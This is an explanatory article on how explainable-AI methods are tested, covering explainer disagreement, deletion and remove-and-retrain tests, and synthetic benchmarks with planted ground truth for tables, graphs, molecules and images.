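# Testing machine-learning explanations: known ground truth and qualitative case studies

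## What an explanation claims and why it is hard to check

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to show people why a trained model gives its outputs. Many of the most accurate models are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and a person who reads those numbers learns almost nothing about why the model rejected a particular loan application or labelled a particular scan "tumour". Researchers have therefore built explainers, which are methods that take a trained model, and usually one input, and return an explanation of the output. It is easy to get an explanation this way, but much harder to find out whether it is true of the model.

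Here *f* is the trained model, *x* is one input and *f(x)* is the output. For example, *f* could be a bank's model for screening loans, *x* an applicant and *f(x)* a refusal. An explainer might return a short list of scores: past bankruptcy +0.5, credit score +0.3, salary −0.1. A positive score means the feature pushed the model towards refusal, and a negative score means it pushed the model away from refusal. This list is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each part of the input for its importance to the output. The parts are words in a sentence, or pixels or patches in a photograph. A heatmap of a photograph's scores is called a saliency map.

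The loan list is a local explanation because it covers one applicant and may be wrong for the next. A global explanation, such as a small decision tree that imitates the model on all applicants, covers *f* as a whole. The two can differ sharply. For example, salary may be the model's strongest feature across the bank's customers but have played almost no part in this refusal. Most research concerns local explanations. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) found that 64% of the papers it reviewed set out to explain single outputs.

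### Correctness and plausibility

The entry "bankruptcy +0.5" is a claim about the bank's model. If the model relies on bankruptcy, the entry is right even if bankruptcy predicts repayment poorly. Correctness, which many papers call faithfulness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation describes the model. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is correct.

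People easily confuse a faulty explanation with a faulty model. Suppose an explainer gives the applicant's postcode as the main reason for refusing a loan, and a loan officer finds this absurd. The model may rely on postcodes, in which case the explanation is correct and has exposed a fault in the model. Or the model may be sound and the explanation wrong. Nauta and colleagues, drawing on several earlier critics, point out that we cannot tell these cases apart by looking at the explanation. A sensible-looking explanation may also be wrong, because a faulty explainer can return the reasons a loan officer hoped to see while the model relies on something else.

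### What test labels leave out

Researchers normally test a model by holding back some labeled data and comparing the model's outputs with the labels. For a loan, the label records whether the borrower repaid. Researchers can use it to check the model's prediction, but it contains no information about how the model reached that prediction.

Suppose that in the bank's records every applicant with a past bankruptcy also has a credit score below 500, and nobody else does. One model could check only for a bankruptcy and another only for a score below 500. They would perform identically on every test drawn from those records, but a correct explanation of one would be wrong for the other. Nauta and colleagues cite a more general result, proved by Anders and colleagues, that for any classifier one can construct another with the same output on every data point but arbitrarily manipulated saliency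 maps.

Checking an explanation properly requires a ground-truth explanation, which the tester can take as correct and score the explainer against. Nobody has one for an ordinary model. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) points out in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that if anyone could read the true importance of each feature from a black-box model, the model would not be a black box and they would not need an explainer. One way to get a ground truth is to construct the data or the model so that the answer is known beforehand. Most practitioners cannot do this because they must explain the model they already have.

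### When explainers disagree

Practitioners can run several explainers and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them conflict. One recalled a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

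To measure the conflict, the researchers compared six explainers in pairs. LIME feeds the model altered copies of the input, fits a simple linear model to the outputs, and reports its coefficients. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, where a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all orders in which features can be added. The other four (plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad) work from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. Since 24 of the 25 interviewees considered the raw scores of different explainers incomparable, the main measures use ranks and signs. Feature agreement is the simplest:

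feature agreement = (number of features in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

Stricter versions count a shared feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign, or both.

Three of the datasets give an idea of the results:

| Data and model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, records of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each; neural network | Rank correlation over all features | Negative for several defendants in 10 of 15 pairs of explainers |
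| AG News, news sentences; recurrent neural network | Rank agreement on the top 11 words | Below 0.1 for most pairs |
| ImageNet, photographs; ResNet-18 | LIME against KernelSHAP, rank correlation over large patches | 0.90 |
| ImageNet, photographs; ResNet-18 | Integrated Gradients against SmoothGrad, rank correlation over pixels | 0.001 |

On COMPAS, scores were higher for feature agreement than for the stricter measures, but this means little because the dataset has only seven features. With *k* = 5, any two top-five lists must share at least three features, so the score cannot fall below 0.6.

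Some of this conflict arises because explainers measure different things. Suppose a model's refusal score is 4 × (missed payments) + 1 × (debt in thousands), and an applicant has one missed payment and a debt of ten thousand. The plain gradient gives 4 for missed payments and 1 for debt, so missed payments rank first. Gradient times input gives 4 and 10, so debt ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because the plain gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in each feature, while gradient times input measures how much each feature contributes to the score. Krishna and colleagues found the same split across their COMPAS models. Plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Two explainers can therefore disagree without either being incorrect, and a bank that wants to tell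 an applicant why she was refused has to know which meaning of "importance" its explainer uses.

Practitioners had no principled way to choose. In a follow-up study, 86% of responses amounted to an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite explainer, or an admission of not knowing what to do. Nor would agreement have settled much, since explainers built on similar principles can share an error. It can also be manufactured: *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, a 2023 follow-up, proposes *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023)

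 by making the amount of disagreement a setting that developers control while they train the model. Explainers that agree because someone trained the model to bring them together supply no new evidence that any of them is correct.

### Deleting the highlighted features

When the correct explanation isn't known, testers usually check the explanation against the model itself. If the highlighted features matter, removing them should change the output. In a deletion test on an image, the tester ranks the pixels by the scores the explanation gives them, replaces the top few per cent with a stand-in such as black or grey, runs the model again and records its probability for the original class. The tester then replaces more pixels and repeats until none are left. The explanation's score is the average of the recorded probabilities, called the area under the deletion curve, and lower is better. An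 insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the top-ranked pixels first, so higher is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) measures faithfulness by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, and its explainer optimises these curves directly.

The test is appealing because it needs no labels or human opinion. But it measures the model's answer on an altered input, which may be unlike anything in the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the effect can be. Its image network, a ResNet-50, classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet test images correctly, but only 0.5% with a random 90% of the pixels replaced. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived the damage, but the original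 network could not use it because the images were so different from those it was trained on.

They therefore proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which deletes the highlighted pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks, and measures how far accuracy drops. This removes much of the strangeness, but it tests a different model from the one the explainer described. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) also found that scores often improved when they processed finished saliency maps without consulting the model or the data, even though such processing cannot add information about the model. They traced the gain to a bias in favour of blurry maps.

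The result also depends on the choice of stand-in. In the two-feature loan model, setting debt to zero lowers the score by 10 and setting missed payments to zero lowers it by 4, so the test favours the explainer that ranks debt first. Nudging each feature by the same small random amount reverses the result, because missed payments then move the score four times as much as debt does. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved that for linear models in general, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are among the best possible explainers when the stand-in is zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are among the best when it is added uniform noise. These are the same two groups as in the disagreement study, so the choice of stand-in partly determines which group scores better. On a ResNet-50, the deletion ranking of more than 15 explainers also changed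 with the stand-in. Insertion rankings changed less, but 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike ordinary ones. None of the stand-ins they tried both removed information well and kept the images close to ordinary ones.

Even when a test gives a clear result, it can be hard to tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem and gives the example of a bird photograph in which LIME correctly scores the bird's body as important. When the tester blanks out the body and the network still predicts "bird", LIME gets a worse evaluation, though the fault may lie with the network's prediction on the altered picture.

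Redundancy in the image causes a similar failure. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) reports that, among the smallest sets of patches that are enough for a confident classification, an average image had about two with no patch in common, and about five if the sets could share one patch. Two saliency maps could therefore highlight entirely different parts of an image and both do well on insertion, while deleting either part alone might barely change the output.

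A high score can also come from the wrong computation inside the model. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) built saliency maps by directly optimising the insertion curve, and these maps got the highest insertion scores in the comparison. When they switched off the internal channels that had supported the network's prediction on the original image, the maps kept 79–82% of their insertion score. The chosen pixels did control the output, but largely through computation the network had not used on the original image. Zhang and McMillan conclude that control over the output is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful attribution. Explainers tuned to the deletion or insertion score therefore deserve particular suspicion.

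Deletion and insertion are only two of several definitions of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists others, including one that requires the attribution scores to add up to the change in output between the input and a reference input. Some explainers meet this requirement by construction. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases in which two definitions rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and argues that the choice between them cannot be a neutral matter of measurement.

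### How researchers have evaluated explainers

Nauta and colleagues searched twelve major computer-science conferences for papers from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked reasonable. Some quantitative evaluation was included in 58%, and a user study in 22% (a paper could count towards both). Fewer than a quarter of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, recruited domain experts.

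The 58% is less reassuring than it sounds, because the review divides explanation quality into twelve properties and the largest group of papers with quantitative results, 73 of them, measured only one. Often that property was coherence, the review's term for agreement with what people already believe, which is a quantitative measure of plausibility. The share of papers with quantitative evaluation did rise slightly over the period.

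*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) identified 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations without human subjects, and sorted their more than 400 metrics into 41 groups. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a ground truth attached to a dataset. The group that includes deletion tests has 75 publications, and tests on transparent models, whose reasoning anyone can read, have 12. These figures count proposals and do not show how often anyone uses them. In some of the datasets used by the largest group, the designer planted the answer, while in others people marked the regions they thought should matter. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that scores against human markings tend to reflect plausibility, because a model may not rely on the regions a person would choose.

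## Building datasets with a known explanation

A tester who cannot find out the correct explanation of an existing model can decide on one before training a new model. The tester invents a rule for the label, generates data that follow the rule, trains a model on them, and checks whether an explainer picks out the features in the rule. Nauta and colleagues call this the controlled synthetic data check. Their definition also has the tester check that the model follows the reasoning it should, for instance by reporting almost perfect accuracy, before evaluating whether the explanation shows the same reasoning as the process that generated the data. They list 18 papers that used the check, out of 361 examined.

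### The procedure on a small example

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a rule that computes the label from some of the features.
2. Generate inputs at random and apply the rule to label them.
3. For each input, record which features the rule used. This record is the ground-truth explanation.
4. Train an ordinary model on the inputs and labels, without the record.
5. Run the explainer on the trained model, using inputs held back from training.
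6. Compare each explanation with the record for that input.

Suppose each input has six features, *x1* to *x6*, and each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is *x1* XOR *x2*, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1 and 0 otherwise. The other four features are noise. The correct explanation is therefore the mask {*x1*, *x2*}, a list of the relevant features without scores.

Neither feature alone predicts the label. Among inputs with *x1* = 1, half have *x2* = 0 and so get the label 1, while the other half get the label 0. Inputs with *x1* = 0 are split the same way. Each feature has exactly zero correlation with the label, so someone who compared each feature with the label separately could not tell these two from the noise.

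A linear rule makes a much easier test. If the label were 2*x1* + *x2*, each relevant feature would raise it by a fixed amount whatever the value of the other, so an explainer that examined features one at a time would find both. A worthless explainer that ignored the model and correlated each feature with the label would also find both. On the XOR data, that second explainer fails because it gives all six features a score of zero.

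More serious methods can fail too. If LIME's altered copies of the input cover the four combinations of *x1* and *x2* equally, its linear fit gives both features a coefficient of zero. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, which restores some of the signal, so its success depends on its settings. Shapley values do identify both features. For an input with *x1* = *x2* = 1, a perfect model outputs 0, and the average output over all inputs is ½. Adding *x1* before *x2* leaves the expected output at ½, while adding it after *x2* lowers the output from ½ to 0. Averaging the two orders gives *x1* a value of −¼, *x2* gets the same, and each noise feature gets 0.

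A deletion test would not help on some of these inputs. If *x1* and *x2* are both already 0 and the replacement value is 0, deleting them changes nothing, so the correct mask scores no better than a mask of noise features. Comparing the explanation with the record avoids this problem because it does not require altering the input.

Nauta and colleagues note that this check covers which features discriminate between the labels, but not necessarily how the model combines them. The mask {*x1*, *x2*} would also be correct if the rule were "*x1* AND *x2*", so an explainer can pass without revealing how the model combines the two. The mask is also a data ground truth, meaning the features that determine the label in the process that generated the data. The tester wants the model ground truth, the features the trained model actually uses. With XOR, the two are unlikely to differ if the model is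 accurate, because a model that ignored either feature would be right only half the time. Under many other rules, accuracy doesn't guarantee that they match.

### Tables of numbers

Some of the earliest planted rules were weighted sums. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, describe a benchmark by Cortez and Embrechts that computes the label from a formula such as

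*a*(*x*) = *w1x1* + *w2x2* + … + *wDxD*

and treats the weights as the correct importances. Another of its functions passes each feature through a sine curve first. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use a version with three features between 0 and 1, in which the label is 1 when

0.5 sin(π*x1*/2) + 0.25 sin(π*x2*/2) + 0.125 sin(π*x3*/2) > 0.6

Going by the weights, *x1* matters most and *x3* least. This ranking is reasonable as a global explanation but can be wrong for a single row, because the sine curve flattens as a feature approaches 1. In a row with *x1* = 1 and *x2* = 0, a small change in *x1* hardly moves the sum, while a small change in *x2* moves it by about 0.39 times that change. An explainer that measures sensitivity and ranks *x2* first on this row is right, but it scores lower when compared with the weights. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that this benchmark and several later ones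 fix importance once for the whole dataset, which makes them unsuitable for testing local explanations.

In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) tested their own explainer, L2X, a neural network that learns to select the most informative features of each input. They used four datasets in which each row has ten features and a formula determines the probability that its label is 1. In one of these formulas, the relevant features change from row to row.

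| Dataset | Formula (a higher value makes label 1 more likely) | Correct features |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | *x1* × *x2* | 1 and 2 |
| Orange skin | *x1*² + *x2*² + *x3*² + *x4*² − 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Nonlinear additive | −100 sin(2*x1*) + 2 × (size of *x2*) + *x3* + exp(−*x4*) | 1 to 4 |
| Switch | Orange-skin formula on features 2–5, or additive formula on features 6–9, depending on *x1* | 1 to 5, or 1 and 6 to 9 |

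Most features are random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero. The XOR formula makes label 1 more likely when *x1* and *x2* have the same sign, so again neither feature predicts the label alone. In the switch dataset, *x1* comes from one of two bell curves, centred on 3 and −3. The curve determines which other features matter, so no single ranking of features can be right for every row.

Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on each dataset and compared six explainers on 10,000 rows per dataset, using the ranks each explainer gave to the correct features. On orange skin, where each relevant feature affects the label regardless of the others' values, all six came close to the best possible score, so the results gave little reason to prefer any of them. On the XOR data, L2X, KernelSHAP and DeepLIFT (which traces the difference between the output and a reference output back through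 the network) did better than LIME, the plain gradient and gradient times input.

L2X did best on the other two datasets, but it had an advantage because the researchers set the number of features it selects to the number in the rule. Nobody would know that number for an ordinary model. The recorded answers also don't reflect how much each feature matters. In the additive formula, the sine term runs from −100 to 100, while the other three terms usually add up to less than 10. The first feature therefore determines most labels almost by itself, yet the mask counts all four as equally correct.

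*INVASE* (Yoon, 2019) introduced an explainer that can select a different number of features for each input, and tested it on synthetic and real data. The four datasets above could not test that ability fully, because the number of relevant features never changes within a dataset. Even the switch rule always uses five. A better test would switch between, say, a two-feature rule and a four-feature rule, and count both the features the explainer missed and those it wrongly selected.

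#### Exact Shapley values

To check an explainer that reports Shapley values, the tester needs the correct values as well as a mask. Computing them requires the model's average output given each possible set of known features. With 11 features, there are 2,048 sets. For each set, the tester needs many rows that match the input on the known features, and a real dataset may contain none.

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by generating features from distributions with known formulas. Its library, XAI-Bench, includes Gaussian (bell-curve) features, mixtures of Gaussians and categorical features, with four kinds of rule for the label. When some Gaussian features are known, the rest follow another Gaussian distribution that the tester can calculate exactly. For example, if two features each have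 mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5, learning that *x2* = 2 raises the expected value of *x1* from 0 to 1 and reduces its variance to 0.75. The tester can then draw as many matching rows as necessary. The amount of computation still doubles with every extra feature, so the method suits tables with few features.

Even when the distribution is known, the tester has to choose what "average output" means. Suppose a model outputs *x1* and ignores *x2*, the input is *x1* = *x2* = 2, and the correlation is again 0.5. Adding *x1* first raises the expected output from 0 to 2, and adding *x2* then changes nothing. Adding *x2* first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, because a high *x2* suggests a high *x1*, and adding *x1* then raises it to 2. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 1.5 for *x1* and 0.5 for *x2*, so *x2* gets a quarter of the credit even though the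 model never uses it.

This is the observational version. XAI-Bench also offers an interventional version, which treats the unknown features as independent of the known ones and gives *x1* the full 2 and *x2* nothing. Liu and colleagues recommend the interventional version for questions about a model, such as why it denied a loan, and the observational one for questions about the data, such as which genes affect the response to a drug. Even an exact ground-truth Shapley value can therefore be the wrong one for the question being studied. The interventional values are better suited to testing correctness in the sense used here.

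The main result from XAI-Bench is that explainers' faithfulness scores generally fell as features became more correlated. Liu and colleagues gave every pair of features the same correlation and raised it from 0 to 0.99. They measured faithfulness by comparing the score an explainer gives each feature with the change in expected output when the tester hides that feature. With independent features and a linear rule, most explainers scored above 0.9 for faithfulness. At a correlation of 0.99, LIME's faithfulness score was as much as 90% lower than with independent features. MAPLE, which combines ideas from local, global and example-based explanation, had scores that fell less on two of the nonlinear rules.

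They also compared explainers with the ground-truth Shapley values, using a neural network trained on a nonlinear additive rule with features correlated at 0.5. SHAP, which assumes independent features, had a correlation of 0.81 with the correct values. SHAPR, a variant built for dependent features, reached 0.93, and random scores were at about zero. BreakDown scored −0.13 but had the best result on a different measure in the same experiment. Part of SHAP's disadvantage may come from how the ground-truth Shapley values were defined. The observational definition uses correlated features to fill in missing ones, so an explainer that assumes independence can score lower even when it describes the model accurately.

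XAI-Bench can also imitate real tabular datasets. Liu and colleagues measured the correlations among the 11 features of a wine-quality dataset, generated Gaussian features with the same correlations, and labelled them with a simple model fitted to the real wines. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the real and simulated features differed by 0.20 on average. Shapley values can be computed for the simulated data but not for the original, though the researchers accept that some gap between synthetic and real data almost certainly remains.

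### Graphs and molecules

Graphs suit this procedure because a designer can plant a whole structure as well as a set of columns. A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph of nodes and edges, such as a molecule or a social network. It usually passes information along the edges, so each node's output depends on its neighbourhood. A motif is a small subgraph planted in a larger graph to determine labels.

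In *GNNExplainer*, Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) built four datasets of this kind, which later researchers also used. To make BA-Shapes, they started with a 300-node random graph from the Barabási–Albert model, in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many connections. They attached 80 five-node "houses", each a square with a triangular roof, to randomly chosen nodes. They then made the pattern less regular by adding random edges, equal in number to a tenth of the graph's size. The GNN must classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as not in a house. For a node in a house, the correct explanation is that house.

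The base of Tree-Cycles is an eight-level balanced binary tree, with 80 six-node rings attached. A tree contains no rings, so the planted pattern stands out from the base. But Ying and colleagues point out that an edge may matter only when another path completes the cycle, so an explainer cannot always add up the contributions of separate edges. The difficulty is similar to XOR. The other two datasets are Tree-Grid, which replaces the rings with three-by-three grids, and BA-Community, which joins two BA-Shapes graphs and gives the nodes numerical features.

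GNNExplainer searches for a small subgraph that preserves the GNN's prediction. The researchers labeled each edge by whether it was inside the correct motif, then checked whether GNNExplainer gave the edges inside it higher scores. On average it beat the alternatives by 17.1%, and by up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid. As with L2X, the explainer was given the size of the correct answer as a setting. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how well it works in ordinary use, where the user has to guess how large the explanation should be.

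Random graphs with house-shaped motifs attached do not look much like the molecules that chemists study. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) used real molecules as inputs and assigned the labels by rule. One task was to detect whether a molecule contains a benzene ring. Another required both a fluoride and a carbonyl group, and a third required an amine, an ether and a benzene ring together. A program can find these groups in any molecule, so it can also list the atoms that an explanation should highlight.

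For the tasks with more than one group, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues used datasets with equal numbers of molecules for every combination. With two groups, P and Q, a quarter of the molecules have both, a quarter only P, a quarter only Q and a quarter neither. Groups can occur together in real molecules, and if every molecule with P also had Q, a GNN could get every label right by detecting only P. In the balanced data, it would get only 75% right that way. They scored explanations only for the best tenth of their trained models, all of which did better than 95%.

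Some molecules have more than one correct explanation. If a molecule contains two benzene rings, either ring justifies the answer "contains benzene". The researchers therefore accepted the first ring, the second or both, and gave the explainer its best score among the three. Otherwise, an explainer that highlighted one ring would score lower for leaving out the other, even though the GNN might have needed only one.

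Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues also included a task in which each atom's importance is a number. The Crippen model, a formula from chemistry, estimates how a molecule divides between water and an oily solvent by adding up a fixed weight for each type of atom. If a GNN is trained to reproduce the total, an explanation of its prediction should give each atom a score that matches its weight. They acknowledge that a GNN could reach the same totals in another way, though they think its accuracy makes this unlikely.

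Across the tasks, Integrated Gradients and class activation mapping (CAM), which takes node scores from the network's last layer, agreed best with the known answers. The researchers also damaged the training data to see whether the explanation scores fell along with the model's performance. That comparison would be hard to interpret without known answers.

### Images

The designer of a photographic dataset can usually control where the relevant object is, but not which of its pixels the network needs. Nauta and colleagues describe a simple case in which Oramas and colleagues generated images of flowers whose class depends on colour. The correct explanation is the coloured area, and the program that drew the flower can supply that area's position.

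CLEVR-XAI applies the idea to questions about computer-rendered scenes of simple objects, such as cubes and spheres. For "What colour is the small sphere?", the correct region is the sphere, and the rendering software can output which pixels belong to it. The correct region is less clear when a question compares several objects, because a model may need to process objects that it then rules out. The benchmark therefore supplies more than one mask for such questions, and a tester has to choose between a narrow and a broad definition of relevance.

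Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe a dataset of composite images, made by cutting objects out of photographs in the MSCOCO collection and pasting them onto scenes from MiniPlaces. Each image has two labels, such as "dog" for the object and "bedroom" for the scene. The tester trains one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then runs the same explainer on both. The explainer should give the dog more importance for the object network than for the scene network. An explainer that only highlights sharp edges or conspicuous shapes fails because it returns similar maps for both networks, even if its map of the dog looks sensible.

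This comparison needs only the difference between the two networks, so it does not require a perfect map for either one. But Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly measure how good a single explanation is. They describe another design that joins patches from several classes into a mosaic and checks whether the explanation falls on patches of the predicted class. Its score depends on where the importance lies and doesn't account for how much importance each part should have.

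The outline of the pasted dog is also only an approximate ground truth. A network might recognise dogs by their ears, in which case a correct map would highlight the ears and leave most of the dog blank. Requiring the map to cover the whole dog would wrongly penalise it. It is safer to treat importance outside the dog as an error than to treat every blank pixel inside it as one. FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds, gives testers finer control because they can remove individual parts of each bird.

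### What the designer controls

The main practical gain is that the answers take almost no work to produce. A generator creates each answer along with the input, whereas a person has to mark the relevant region in every photograph separately. This let Chen and colleagues score 10,000 rows per dataset. Large samples matter because explainers often differ by small amounts. If an explainer is right about half the time, chance typically shifts its measured success rate by about half a percentage point with 10,000 independent cases, and by about 11 points with 20.

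The designer can also change one property of the data and hold the rest fixed. In the XOR example, the tester could raise the number of noise features from four to forty to see whether the explainer still finds the right pair. Guessing two features at random gives the correct mask one time in 15 with six features, but one time in 861 with 42. The tester could also flip 5% of the labels, or make *x3* correlate with *x1*, and measure the effect of each change separately. In a real table, the columns with the strongest correlations may also have the most errors, so no one can tell which caused an explainer to fail. ShapeGGen, a later generator, offers similar settings for graphs.

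The tester also controls how many explanations are valid. Suppose the tester adds a seventh feature that always equals *x1*. Now {*x1*, *x2*} and {*x7*, *x2*} both determine the label, so the tester can list both as acceptable. The two loan models that relied on bankruptcy and on a low credit score had similar redundancy, but it arose by accident in the bank's records. A tester who wants a single answer can generate the features independently, but the data will then look less like a bank's.

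Running thousands of rows through one trained model does not give thousands of independent tests, because an explainer may suit that model and do badly on another with the same accuracy. Liu and colleagues ran ten trials of each experiment and reported the spread. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tried 195 model configurations for each combination of GNN type, explainer and task. For Graph Nets, one of the more complex types, agreement with the known answers varied widely between configurations. They also noticed that agreement declined late in training even when the model was not overfitting, so two testers who stopped training at different points could draw different conclusions about the same explainer.

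## When the model does not use the planted rule

A tester who plants a rule knows which features determine the label, but not which features the trained model uses, because training rewards correct labels however the model reaches them. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of X-rays in which every picture with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on these pictures will learn to detect the cross. If the test counts the tumour as the right answer, it fails a saliency map that correctly highlights the cross and passes one that wrongly highlights the tumour.

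The main objection to scoring explainers against planted answers is that the model may not use the planted rule. The tester knows the rule planted in the data (the data ground truth), but a correct explainer should report what the model uses (the model ground truth). According to Tortorella (2025), such tests on graphs are meant to verify that the extracted subgraphs match the GNN's decision process, ideally with known motifs. The motifs can verify this only if the GNN relies on them.

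The best-known version of the objection comes from *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021). *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) summarises the concern as a possible mismatch between the patterns in the data and the GNN. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), Faber et al. still recommend synthetic benchmarks, where the answer is known, over deletion tests on real graphs, but they warn of five pitfalls: bias terms, redundant evidence, trivially correct explanations, weak models, and architectures that do not fit the task.

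### Motifs the network does not need

In the BA-2Motifs dataset, each graph contains either a five-node house or a five-node cycle, and the GNN has to determine which. Suppose a GNN computes

score = (number of house nodes found) − 4.5

and answers "house" if the score is positive. The 4.5 is a bias term, a constant that training can adjust but that does not depend on the input. In a graph with a house, the five house nodes raise the score to 0.5, so a correct explanation highlights them. In a graph with a cycle, the count is zero and the score of −4.5 comes entirely from the constant. No node contributed to it, yet the recorded answer is the five nodes of the cycle. An explainer that correctly leaves them blank gets no credit.

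In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) found almost exactly this rule in a trained network. Their method trains a GNN and then replaces its neural components with decision trees, so a person can read every step. On BA-2Motifs, the resulting network classified every test graph correctly. Its last layer checks whether at least five nodes are in a state that marks a house, and if not, it classifies the graph as a cycle. The importance scores they derived from the trees covered the whole house in one example graph, but only one of the five cycle nodes in another. The network answers "cycle" because there is no house, and node scores cannot easily express that absence. A tester could avoid the problem by scoring explanations only for the graphs with houses.

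A network may also need only part of a motif. Himmelhuber and colleagues pointed this out for the house motif in datasets such as BA-Shapes, where the GNN classifies each node by its position in a house. Leaving aside the edge that joins the house to the base graph, the two middle nodes have three connections each, and the top and bottom nodes have two. If nodes with exactly three connections are rare in the base graph, a GNN can identify a middle node by counting its connections. A correct explanation then contains only that node's three edges, and the benchmark scores it as missing half of the house's six edges.

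Müller and colleagues found a similar case in Tree-Cycles, the dataset of six-node rings attached to a binary tree. Apart from the root, the tree's own nodes have one connection or three, while ring nodes usually have two. Their network classifies a node as part of a ring if it has neighbours with exactly two connections. In a ring with nodes numbered 1 to 6 in order, node 1's neighbours are nodes 2 and 6, which have a second connection because of nodes 3 and 5. The network passes information along edges for only two rounds, so node 4, which is three steps away, cannot affect how it classifies node 1. The planted explanation includes node 4 anyway. This network also classified every test node correctly.

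Redundancy can also arise between whole motifs, as in the molecules with two benzene rings. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) avoids the problem by not using known answers, because nobody knows which features the GNN learned. Its explainer generates an example graph for a whole class, and the paper checks whether the GNN assigns that graph to the class with a probability near 1. A probability near 1 would show that the generated features are enough to produce the answer, but not that the GNN relies on them in ordinary graphs.

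### High scores from explainers that ignore the model

An explainer can also match the planted answer without using the model. For a node in a house, every other node of the house is at most two steps away, and often only one edge leads out, so highlighting the nearest nodes would recover most of the motif. Personalised PageRank does something similar. It ranks nodes by how often a random walk that keeps returning to its starting node would visit them, and a walk that starts in a house will spend much of its time there.

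Chaszczewicz reports that *GraphFramEx* (2022) tested such baselines on the usual synthetic datasets and found that they almost always beat the explainers designed for GNNs. PageRank would return the same ranking for a trained GNN, an untrained one or none. A high score on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that an explainer describes the model, even when the GNN uses the whole motif. Testers should at least report the score of a baseline that does not use the model. They could also plant the decisive structure further from the node, where a ranking by distance would miss it.

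Zhao (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, deliberately biased a GNN to look for the same failure. The MixMotif dataset attaches motifs to several types of base graph. In the clean version, each motif is equally likely to occur with any type of base. In the biased version, certain motifs tend to occur with certain bases, so a GNN can partly predict the label from the base. Zhao tuned the explainers on the clean GNN, then applied them to the biased one. A good explainer should reveal the difference, but PGExplainer, which trains a second network to select important edges, returned nearly the same motifs for both GNNs.

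PGExplainer would have scored well on the biased GNN if its explanations had been compared with the planted motifs. Those explanations may have been correct, because nobody knows how the biased GNN made its predictions, and it may still have relied largely on the motifs. But the experiment shows why a tester should vary the model as well as the data.

### Weak models and unsuitable architectures

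When a GNN does not use the planted rule, an explainer that correctly reports what the GNN does use is marked wrong. Suppose a GNN uses the planted motif on 80 of 100 graphs and something else on the other 20. A perfect explainer would match the ground truth on 80 graphs, while one that always returned the motif would match it on all 100 and score higher. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues reduced this risk by scoring explanations only for the best tenth of their models. Their results therefore apply to well-trained models on easy tasks, and someone debugging a model often has neither.

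The remaining pitfall is that the architecture can force a network to use nodes that the planted rule ignores. Suppose a node's label is 1 if at least one neighbour is red, and a particular node has one red neighbour and nine grey ones. A GNN layer that adds up its neighbours' signals receives 1 from the red neighbour and 0 from the rest, so the grey nodes have no effect. A layer that averages the signals receives 1/10. Removing five grey nodes would raise the average to 1/5, so in this network each grey node weakens the evidence for label 1. A correct explainer should therefore give the grey nodes negative scores for the averaging network and zero for the adding network, but the ground-truth record contains only the red node in both cases.

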